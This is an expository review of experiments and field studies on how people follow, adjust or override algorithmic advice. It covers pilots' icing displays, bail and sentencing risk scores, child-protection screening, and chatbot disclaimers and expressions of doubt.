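Researchers in aviation and the military compared similar forms of advice long before the hotline experiment. They distinguish a status display, which describes a situation, from a command display, which recommends a response. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared the two in a simulated air-defence task, where people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong information about an aircraft's identity.

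Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment on aircraft icing, which showed that wrong advice can leave pilots worse off than no advice, also compared status displays with command displays. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes three groups of nine pilots. One group had no decision aid, one had a status display that showed where ice had formed, and one had a command display that recommended how to respond.

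Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, give more detail. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking an iced aircraft can produce. Eight approaches involved ice on the wings, eight involved ice on the tailplane, and four involved no ice. The information on the displays was right 70% of the time. The aircraft stalled at these rates:

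| Information from the aid | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Correct | 18.1% |
| Wrong | 88.9% |

If these rates held across all the approaches, an aid that was right 70% of the time would lead to stalls on about 39% of approaches, more than the 30% without an aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to bring the stall rate down to 30%.

The table combines the two displays, so it does not show how much of the harm came from commands. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports that wrong information was especially harmful with command displays, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Correct information helped with either display. Each group had only nine pilots, so the size of any difference between the displays is uncertain.

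Pilots with a correct status display handled icing better than unaided pilots, whereas non-experts on the hotline benefited little from flags. One likely reason is that the display gave pilots information they could not easily get themselves. Bragg and colleagues describe a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots cannot always see the tailplane. Participants on the hotline had read the same summary that the model used, so a flag gave them only a second opinion on it.

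The researchers' advice to designers was not entirely consistent. The 2001 abstract recommends status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, recommend choosing between commands and status displays according to the situation. A command may be better when a pilot must respond to a stall at once, even if it is sometimes wrong, while a status display may be better when there is more time or a wrong action would be disastrous. The later advice is more useful, because no aid is perfectly reliable and a pilot in a stall may not have time to work out a response from a status display.

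### More direct advice in medicine

Recent medical studies do not support a general rule that less prescriptive advice is safer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians deciding how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, saw a recommended treatment, options to consider, options to avoid, or no AI advice. Those who saw a recommended treatment chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12).

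Physicians who saw the recommendations also seem to have kept using their own judgement. Always following the recommendations would have given poor results, yet these physicians did fairly well, and the researchers suggest that they may have been better at overcoming poor advice than physicians who saw the other forms. However, none of the three forms of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no AI, so the experiment is stronger evidence of which form is better than of whether any of them helps.

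Part of the gap may again come from the content of the advice. Always following the advice on which options to avoid would have led to the optimal treatment only 43.2% of the time, about as often as physicians chose it without AI. A physician who rules out a bad treatment must still choose among the rest. This advice also differs from a flag because it names actions, though only ones to reject. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a broad preference for less directive advice than against the findings on hotline flags.

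*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) is closer to the comparison of status and command displays. Participants made decisions about time-critical medical events with no AI, with an AI summary of the information, or with both a summary and a recommendation. Only the combination improved their decisions compared with no AI. The researchers suggest that a conflicting recommendation challenges people to consider other decisions, which a summary alone may not have done. If so, a recommendation can prompt thought as well as replace it. But some participants still made the wrong decision after receiving a correct recommendation.

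The value of a recommendation may depend on how good the AI is. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that gave direct recommendations with an "Analyzer", which gave less direct support, and a "Devil's Advocate". The recommender reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. The Devil's Advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. When the AI performed badly, the Analyzer reduced both kinds of error, which is better than only lowering reliance. This suggests that some forms of indirect advice can help people choose which outputs to accept, although there was little sign that the hotline flags did so.

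### Testing the word "suggestion"

A hotline could present the same sentence, "call for police help", under the heading "suggestion", "recommendation" or "decision". None of these experiments isolated the effect of that label on how often people follow an aid, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

The closest test is *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), a randomised experiment that varied the wording around recommendations to job seekers. Its three versions had the same informational content. One gave direct advice, one justified the recommendation by what similar job seekers did, and one drew attention to biases that can affect a job search. The effects were very similar, and the researchers concluded that content mattered much more than presentation. This makes a large effect from a one-word label less likely, at least for decisions that people make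 over days or weeks. But all three versions presented the advice as a recommendation, not as a decision that someone had already made.

Other studies call AI output a "suggestion" without testing the effect of that word. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) describes AI output in decision aids as a suggestion that the user may ignore. Its experiments with more than 1,100 online workers varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human, but not what the advice was called. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people did two writing tasks, some of them with an "AI suggestion", which was a finished answer in one task and an outline in the other. People's writing matched the AI's more closely when the suggestion was a finished answer, but the tasks also differed, and both forms of help were called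 suggestions.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) includes a method for classifying language models' advice as suggestive ("You might want to try...") or as taking a stronger stance, for example by using imperatives. The method can measure how often a model's advice is suggestive, but not whether readers treat the two kinds of advice differently.

A direct test would give every group the same outputs, some right and some wrong, and change only the label. If the effect is small, the test would need to be larger than the hotline experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,370 independent decisions in each group. Each hotline group made about 630 to 910 decisions per type of participant, and these were not fully independent because each person made eight.

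The test should also keep the label separate from a formal right to override the output and from a disclaimer that it may be wrong, since each of these gives users extra information. Even if labeling every output a "suggestion" led to more overrides, it probably wouldn't make them more selective, because the same word on every output doesn't help users tell which ones are wrong.

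## Forecasts and risk scores that people may change or reject

Participants in the hotline experiment could reject the model's recommendations, yet many still followed biased ones. Being free to change or reject an output can also affect whether people use an aid at all. Someone who expects a forecast to be badly wrong now and then may refuse to use it if they have to follow it exactly, but accept it if they can correct what look like mistakes. In that case, letting people change or reject the output would increase their reliance on it.

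### Permission to adjust a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this idea a year after reporting that people avoid a statistical model once they have seen it err. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told them that a model used the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

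Most participants had to choose either their own forecasts or the model's for all 20 students. Groups differed in what they could do with the model's forecasts. A second experiment tested smaller adjustments with 816 online participants.

| Experiment | Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% | None |
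| First | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| First | Any change, on 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 percentiles |
| Second | None | 47% | None |
| Second | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |
| Second | Up to 5 percentiles on every forecast | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| Second | Up to 2 percentiles on every forecast | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |

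Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors on average and earned more because more of them used the model, not because they were better forecasters. Earlier studies had often found that people make a model's forecasts worse by adjusting them, but a tight limit on adjustments keeps the added error small. If the model is off by 17.5 percentiles on average and a person moves each forecast by at most 2, their average error cannot exceed 19.5. People who relied on their own forecasts had no such limit on their error, and some made very large errors.

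An adjustment of 2 percentiles can correct only a little of a 17.5-percentile error, so people who chose the model under that limit were probably not counting on their ability to correct it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over a forecast but are not very sensitive to how much. However, each participant saw only one limit, so someone offered 2 percentiles might have cared about the difference if the researchers had also offered 10.

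Letting people adjust the model changed their choices without obviously changing their opinion of it. In the first two experiments, the researchers found no notable differences between the groups in confidence in the model or in estimates of its accuracy. A third experiment, with 818 participants, suggests that opinions may change with use. Participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, then learned how they had done and chose a method for ten more. People who had been allowed to adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to think it forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose it again. Those who could adjust it by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit, and their later forecasts were more accurate.

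The same team repeated the main result with a different forecasting task. They also found that people were more willing to use forecasts from a previous participant with no expertise when they could modify those forecasts. The wish for some control therefore does not depend on a special belief about machines. Other researchers have extended the idea to control over how a model is built. Miyake, Ozaki and colleagues report in *Adjusting Doctor’s Reliance on AI Through Labeling for Training Data* that Cheng and Chouldechova found in 2023 that people were more likely to use a model, and made smaller errors, when they could influence its training.

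In their own experiment, published in 2025, Miyake and colleagues had 25 radiologists and radiographers in Japan choose, for each of 40 chest X-rays, whether to outline the diaphragm themselves or use an AI. On the first ten images, people who chose the AI handed over the task without seeing the result. On the other 30, they saw the AI's lines and could redraw them, label them as correct or incorrect, or label them and then redraw any they had called incorrect. The published test statistics imply that use of the AI rose by about 32 percentage points when people could redraw the lines, 30 when they could label them, and 33 when they could do both.

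Labelling did not change the lines, but it increased use of the AI almost as much as redrawing did. Radiologists may therefore have used the AI more mainly because they could see its output. A radiologist who cannot see the AI's lines cannot check them, and can reasonably refuse to use it. Practice could also explain part of the increase, since the ten images without either function always came first.

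Greater use of the lines was not necessarily an improvement. A radiologist with more than 20 years of experience had drawn the "AI" lines and made deliberate mistakes on four of the 40 images. Miyake and colleagues did not compare accuracy between conditions, so nobody knows whether the participants who could correct the lines did so where it was needed.

In both sets of experiments, people without the extra permission had to use the output unchanged or not use it at all. Officials who work with risk scores rarely have that choice. The score is in the file whether they want it or not, and they decide how closely to follow it.

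### Recommendations that officials may reject

In Kentucky, judges decide over the phone, in a few minutes, whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail before trial. By early 2011, they could hear whether a checklist rated the person's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. That June, a new law added a recommendation that people with a low or moderate rating should not have to post money. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

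In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. The checklist stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges who already knew a defendant's rating no new information about risk. Of about 131,000 cases, 90% had a low or moderate rating. In those cases, the rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, which had no recommendation. The starting rate was 31%.

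The law also required judges to consider the rating, which had been optional, so some of the rise may come from judges who had not used it before. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she finds that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Few people near that line avoided money bail before, so this is a rise of about 5 or 6 percentage points. She finds that release without money bail also rose by about 15 points among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though a judge would have recognised them as low risk without a checklist.

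If the share rose from 31% to about 46%, judges still set money bail in about 54% of the cases where the law recommended against it. Before June 2011, with no recommendation to override, they had set it in 69% of such cases. The recommendation therefore had a large effect, a drop of about 15 percentage points, even though judges overrode it more often than they followed it. The override rate alone does not reveal that effect.

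The override rate also depends on how researchers average it. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the median Kentucky judge released 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. This need not contradict Albright's data, because a median across judges counts each judge equally, while an average over cases gives more weight to judges who hear more of them.

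Virginia introduced a sentencing score statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who would otherwise face jail or prison. The judge's form had a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which was ticked for anyone whose score was low enough. The alternative was usually probation or a shorter time in jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. But people who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

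Yet over the same years, about 80% of all felony sentences in Virginia complied with the state's guidelines, which makes its judges look obedient. The two figures are compatible because the ticked box added a lighter sentence to the range that counted as compliant, without removing the usual one. A judge who ignored the box and imposed the usual jail term had therefore complied. Only a sentence outside the range required a written justification.

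Even the group that qualified for the recommendation changed over time. Officials first set the cut-off to pick out the lowest-risk quarter of offenders, but by 2016, according to *Judging Risk*, 46% of those eligible for the assessment scored as low risk. Rates from different years may therefore describe different mixes of people.

Judges often departed from the recommendations to be lenient with young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending and raised the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence, and the score did not account for this. After courts began using the score, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the courts where the score had the most influence,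 judges were also more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores.

In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac still found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. A later analysis of more than 50,000 convictions seems more favourable. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that a recommendation increased low-risk offenders' likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Both results can be true if judges sent fewer low-risk offenders to jail and more high-risk ones, leaving the total unchanged.

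### Overriding wrong scores

Overrides improve decisions only if people make them in the right cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random ones. Like Ben, the driver who ignored his app on the wrong days, these judges could not tell which recommendations were bad.

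Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have done better. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, calculated from public records about the children and adults involved. When a child's predicted risk of being removed from home reached 18, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

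A software fault sometimes caused facts in the records to be read as zero, making the score on the screen too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the score was introduced, excluding those that staff had to investigate by law.

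Staff and their supervisors declined to investigate 34% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 43% of those that had the label only because of the fault. They also caught many scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others.

The score did influence them. Before August 2016, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the mandatory label under a correct score. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of them, although the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

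De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can identify and override mistaken scores. Their results are good evidence that staff kept using their own information, but weaker evidence that staff knew which scores were mistaken. Someone might weigh the score together with the phone call and the family's records. If a fault raises the score but the call and the records suggest little danger, that person will investigate less often than usual, even without suspecting the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues also do not report how many cases had a false mandatory label, so the difference between 34% and 43% is hard to judge.

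The investigations' outcomes suggest that this independent judgement was useful. Among investigated cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest. Staff could still open the original records, which showed the correct history, and they had learned the job before the score existed. New employees who have always had a score might be less likely to look for other evidence, which would make them more vulnerable to automation bias.

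Judges have been less successful at resisting errors. Albright describes work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that clerical mistakes that made sentencing recommendations too high or too low changed the sentences judges imposed. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of such errors in Maryland. For violent offences, judges there tended to accept mistakenly lenient recommendations but discount mistakenly harsh ones, whereas judges who could spot any error would have discounted both.

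### Reading an override rate

Allegheny's staff and supervisors declined about a third of the investigations labelled "mandatory", while Kentucky's judges rejected more than half of the outputs called recommendations. The labels may have contributed to the difference, but so may the cases, the tools' accuracy and the effort each override took.

Staff at public job centres in Poland overrode their computer program far less often. From 2014, the program sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The foundation suggested that staff lacked time, worried about their supervisors' reaction, or thought that the computer was objective.

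Such a low rate could mean that staff relied too much on the program, or that they usually agreed with it. In an invented example, two offices each handle 1,000 cases and override the same number of outputs.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which staff working alone would have decided differently | 40 | 300 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Disagreements in which staff gave way to the tool | 50% | 93% |

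Staff in Office B defer to the tool almost every time they would have disagreed with it, while those in Office A defer half the time. The override rates are identical because they are calculated over all cases, including those in which nobody had a reason to object. To tell the offices apart, a researcher would need to record what staff decided before they saw the output. Even then, the 93% would not prove that Office B relies on the tool too much, because deferring is the best policy if the tool is usually right in a disagreement and staff cannot tell when it is wrong.

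Override rates can also miss changes that people make before the tool produces a score. An official who thinks a score will come out wrong may rephrase a question or record an ambiguous answer to get the result they want. The score then differs from what the tool would otherwise have produced, but the office's records show that the official followed the tool.

### When a mistake against the advice costs more

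Fear of a supervisor's reaction is different from a belief about accuracy. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this difference mathematically. In the model, a recommendation affects a decision by giving the decision-maker information, as economists usually assume. It also changes how much the decision-maker minds a mistake, because a mistake made against the recommendation is worse for them personally.

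They give two reasons for this extra penalty. An official who overrules a recommendation may face an audit or public criticism if things go badly. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, measured from a reference point, and the recommended action may become that point.

For example, suppose a judge must either jail a defendant before trial or release them. The penalty is 1 point for jailing someone who would have caused no trouble and 3 points for releasing someone who commits a crime or misses court. After considering all the information, including any recommendation, the judge puts the chance of misconduct at 20%. Now suppose that criticism of the judge adds 2 points to the penalty for a bad release if the algorithm had recommended jail.

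| | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of jail | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cost | 20% × 3 = 0.6 | 80% × 1 = 0.8 | Release |
| Extra cost for going against a recommendation to jail | 20% × 5 = 1.0 | 80% × 1 = 0.8 | Jail |

The judge believes the same thing about the defendant in both rows, and can have the same opinion of the algorithm's accuracy. Only the personal cost of a mistake has changed. Over many cases, this moves the point at which the judge stops releasing people:

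Release if the chance of misconduct ≤ cost of a wrong jailing ÷ (cost of a wrong jailing + cost of a wrong release)

Without the extra cost, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. With it, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%. The judge therefore jails defendants whose risk he or she puts between 17% and 25%, even though that estimate and the true costs to society favour releasing them.

A recommendation to release can make a judge more lenient. In Albright's version of the argument, it protects the judge, who can point to it if the defendant commits misconduct. If that protection reduces the judge's penalty for a bad release from 3 points to 2, the highest risk of misconduct the judge will accept rises from 25% to 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 33%. The judge will then release a defendant with a 30% risk, whom they would have jailed without the recommendation.

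McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the algorithm's advice. Correcting the judge's mental model of the algorithm would not solve this problem, because the judge in the example has not misjudged the algorithm. If people are reluctant to overrule one recommendation, such as jail, the algorithm should give it less often. It could also give no recommendation when it is least certain, leaving the judge free to act on what they have seen in court. This withholds some information, but that information is least useful in borderline cases, where the pressure to conform harms decisions most.

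The Kentucky reform fits the model well. Judges changed their decisions even though they already knew the risk ratings, which suggests that the recommendations mattered as more than information. Albright explains in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) that some of the blame for a lenient decision could now fall on the legislature. But she had no direct measure of whether judges worried about blame. Judges may also have taken the law as a sign of what the state wanted, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing.

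*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Their views of the algorithm's accuracy are unlikely to have changed and reverted so quickly, so the result is good evidence that personal consequences for judges affect these decisions. It is less clear that the recommendation created those consequences, because a judge worried about voters might detain more high-risk defendants without any algorithm.

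Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders allowed longer sentences for people with high scores and did not recommend shorter ones for anybody, yet sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that judges felt able to be lenient when a score was low because it would help protect them from political criticism if the person offended again. Several judges told them in interviews that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

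### The advisory label in law

Courts and legislators have had to decide how much it matters that an official or a company may reject a score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing. It held that the score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must explain what other factors support the sentence. It also required a written warning in any report that presents the score to a judge. The warning has to mention these points:

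- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside knows how it weighs the factors.
- The score is based on data about groups and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend.
- Some studies have questioned whether it rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
- It compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked its accuracy on Wisconsin's population.

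Stevenson and Doleac cite the case as an example of how little courts have restricted these tools. The warnings about the score's serious limitations could lower a judge's opinion of it, but they include no error rate and no way to recognise a wrong score. They also don't change the consequences of a mistake for the judge, who may still expect more criticism for ignoring a high score than for following it.

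In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under EU data-protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and passes it to lenders. The agency argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

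Under this ruling, a company cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions just by leaving the last step to someone else. The rules apply even if the bank is right to follow the score, because they protect the applicant's rights as well as the quality of the decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and decide to disregard, override or reverse an output. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules, including this one, until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

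Awareness of automation bias probably helps a little, as it did in Skitka's flight task. People also need to be able to override the output, but the judges in Kentucky and the job-centre staff in Poland could all do so, and they did it at very different rates. An office that wants people to override wrong outputs could also make departing from the score no harder than following it, for example by asking for a written reason for either choice and reviewing bad outcomes the same way after both.

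## Chatbot answers with disclaimers and expressions of doubt

Wisconsin judges read the same written warning about COMPAS for every defendant they sentence. Chatbot companies use a similar notice, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which applies to every answer. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations, which can be as fluent and confident as true ones. Users learn from the notice that some answers are wrong, but they can't use it to identify which ones.

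A chatbot can also express doubt about a single answer. If it opens one reply with "I'm not sure, but..." and the next with a plain "yes", the user has a reason to treat the two replies differently.

### Why doubt has to track error

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, while a user working alone would get 70% right on any group of the questions. If all 100 answers carry the same disclaimer, the user is in the same position as the driver with the navigation app and still does best by accepting every answer.

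Now suppose the chatbot expresses doubt in 20 of its 100 answers. The user accepts the other 80 and answers those 20 questions alone, getting 14 right.

| Where the doubt appears | Plain answers that are right | Doubtful answers that are right | User's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 12 right ones | 78 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 92 |
| On 20 answers at random | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 86 |

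In the first row, the doubtful answers are right only 60% of the time, so the user gains by replacing them. In the second row, the user discards answers that are as accurate as the rest. Expressing doubt about individual answers therefore helps people choose which ones to trust only if the doubt appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

A standing notice can still indirectly help people decide which answers to accept if it prompts them to check the answers against other evidence. The benefit comes from what they find, so it depends on whether they have such evidence.

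### A disclaimer, highlighted words or an unstated answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways of making people more careful with a chatbot's advice. They recruited 400 online workers and analysed the answers of 397. Each participant answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers randomly gave participants good or bad advice, so the results don't show how often GPT-4o errs on such questions.

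One group saw a plain recommendation with a short explanation. The others saw one of these versions:

- **Disclaimer.** The same advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- **Highlighting.** Red or pink marked the words to which the model had given a low probability as it wrote.
- **Implicit answer.** The advice argued for an LSAT option without naming it, or set out the calculation for a jar without the last step.

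The table shows how often participants followed unhelpful advice (over-reliance) and rejected helpful advice (under-reliance) when the advice differed from their first answer. For the jars, participants counted as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards the model's number.

| Advice | LSAT over-reliance | LSAT under-reliance | Jar over-reliance | Jar under-reliance |
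|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the LSAT questions, highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced over-reliance, but under-reliance seemed to rise, though not significantly. Both kinds of error fell only with the disclaimer. Participants who saw plain advice were 1.17 times as likely to follow it when it was right as when it was wrong. With the disclaimer, the ratio was 1.62, a significant improvement (p = .04).

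This is thin evidence that disclaimers make people more selective. Bo and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and a p-value of .04 would not be significant after an ordinary correction for testing three versions of the advice. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. Overall accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it, but final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. One reason may be that the researchers counted a switch from one wrong option to another as over-reliance. Because 64% of first answers were wrong, many of the switches counted as over-reliance did not lower accuracy.

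If the LSAT result is real, the most likely explanation is that the disclaimer led people to check the model's argument against the question in front of them. However, they spent about as long on the advice as people who saw no disclaimer, which counts against this explanation. In the jar task, people had little to check the advice against, because many of the beans were hidden. Those who saw the disclaimer gave the advice less weight on average but were not clearly better at telling good estimates from bad ones.

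A low probability for a highlighted word does not mean that the statement is false. A model may divide probability between two synonyms in a true sentence, and it may give every word of a false sentence a high probability. Participants saw that the colours meant uncertain or slightly uncertain, but not how the researchers had chosen the words. They could easily have mistaken uncertainty about wording for uncertainty about the answer.

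The drawback of implicit answers is that they are harder to use. In the jar task, participants followed helpful and unhelpful implicit answers at about the same rate. Some may have decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the effort.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, before and after the advice. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they were wrong to follow or reject the model's advice than when they were right to. This difference was significant across the whole sample, but among the individual groups only in the one with highlighting. Among people who switched to the model's answer, only those with the disclaimer gained less confidence from bad advice than from good. In the jar task, only the implicit-answer group gained significantly more confidence when they were right to follow or reject the advice than when they were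 wrong to.

### First-person doubt and general doubt

An earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), tested expressions of doubt about individual answers. In September 2023, the researchers asked 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. They adapted answers from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and showed them to three groups as the output of a fictional search engine. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. All participants could also search the internet.

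For one group, half the answers opened with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". For another, half opened with general phrases such as "It's not clear, but...". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| Group | Agreed with the system | Confidence in its answers (1–5) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
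| General doubt | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and confidence and increased accuracy. General doubt had effects in the same direction, but none was statistically significant. But the two doubtful groups did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures, so the experiment is weak evidence that first-person wording matters. The groups differed most clearly in their desire to use the system, which was lower after first-person doubt (2.91 out of 5) than after general doubt (3.36).

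A further analysis suggests that the two phrasings may work differently. It breaks down the share of questions participants got right by whether the system was right and whether its answer expressed doubt.

| Group | System right, plain | System right, doubtful | System wrong, plain | System wrong, doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| General doubt | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

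People who never saw any doubt answered 33.0% of questions correctly when the system was wrong. The first-person group did better even on wrong answers that expressed no doubt. Seeing "I'm not sure" in some answers may have made this group warier of every answer, which is also the purpose of a standing notice. General doubt seems to have affected mainly the answers in which it appeared. Kim and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so a new experiment would need to confirm the pattern.

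The researchers added doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. Participants apparently assumed that it did, which is a sensible mental model of a system that hedges. When asked why the system expressed doubt, 102 of 186 gave reasons such as that it had failed to find an answer or had found conflicting sources.

Expressions of doubt added at random could still increase accuracy. The system was right only half the time, while people working without it got 74% right, so relying on it less was likely to help. Participants in the first-person group reported using their own internet searches for 34% of answers that included an expression of doubt and 23% of those that didn't.

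The same doubt could reduce accuracy if the system were right more often. Doubt expressed in general terms lowered participants' accuracy by 11.7 percentage points when the system was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong. If these effects held for a system that was right 90% of the time, every 100 answers with random doubt would lead to about 10.5 fewer correct decisions when the system was right and about 1.5 more when it was wrong. Random doubt in general terms would help only if the system was right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person doubt, the limit would be about 74%.

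A chatbot that expressed doubt mainly when its answers were wrong would avoid most of that loss. According to Kim and colleagues, studies found that earlier models were often overconfident and that their expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly. Mark Steyvers and others showed in 2025 that matching a model's wording to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. This requires the model's internal confidence to help predict whether its answers are correct.

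### Standing notices on organisations' chatbots

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) report a randomised trial in which a standing warning did not change how medical students responded to ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Similarly, adding the word "Verify" to every direction had no effect in Skitka's flight task.

Bo and colleagues' disclaimer may have worked better on the LSAT because it was new to participants, who read it only a few times. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears on every answer, as they do with frequent false alarms. But the two experiments also used different tasks and participants, and the LSAT improvement may have been due to chance.

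Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to chatbots run by companies, hospitals and public bodies. They distinguish between how a warning might change whether people suspect an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. A traveller could suspect that an airline's chatbot is wrong about refunds but follow its answer anyway because the actual policy is hard to find.

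General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies reviewed. In one study, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Source links were more promising, probably because they make checking easier, and so were descriptions of where a system tends to fail. Few of the studies involved real customers of an organisation's chatbot, and most measured reliance but not suspicion or checking. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people did not believe it, did not bother to check, or checked and missed the error.

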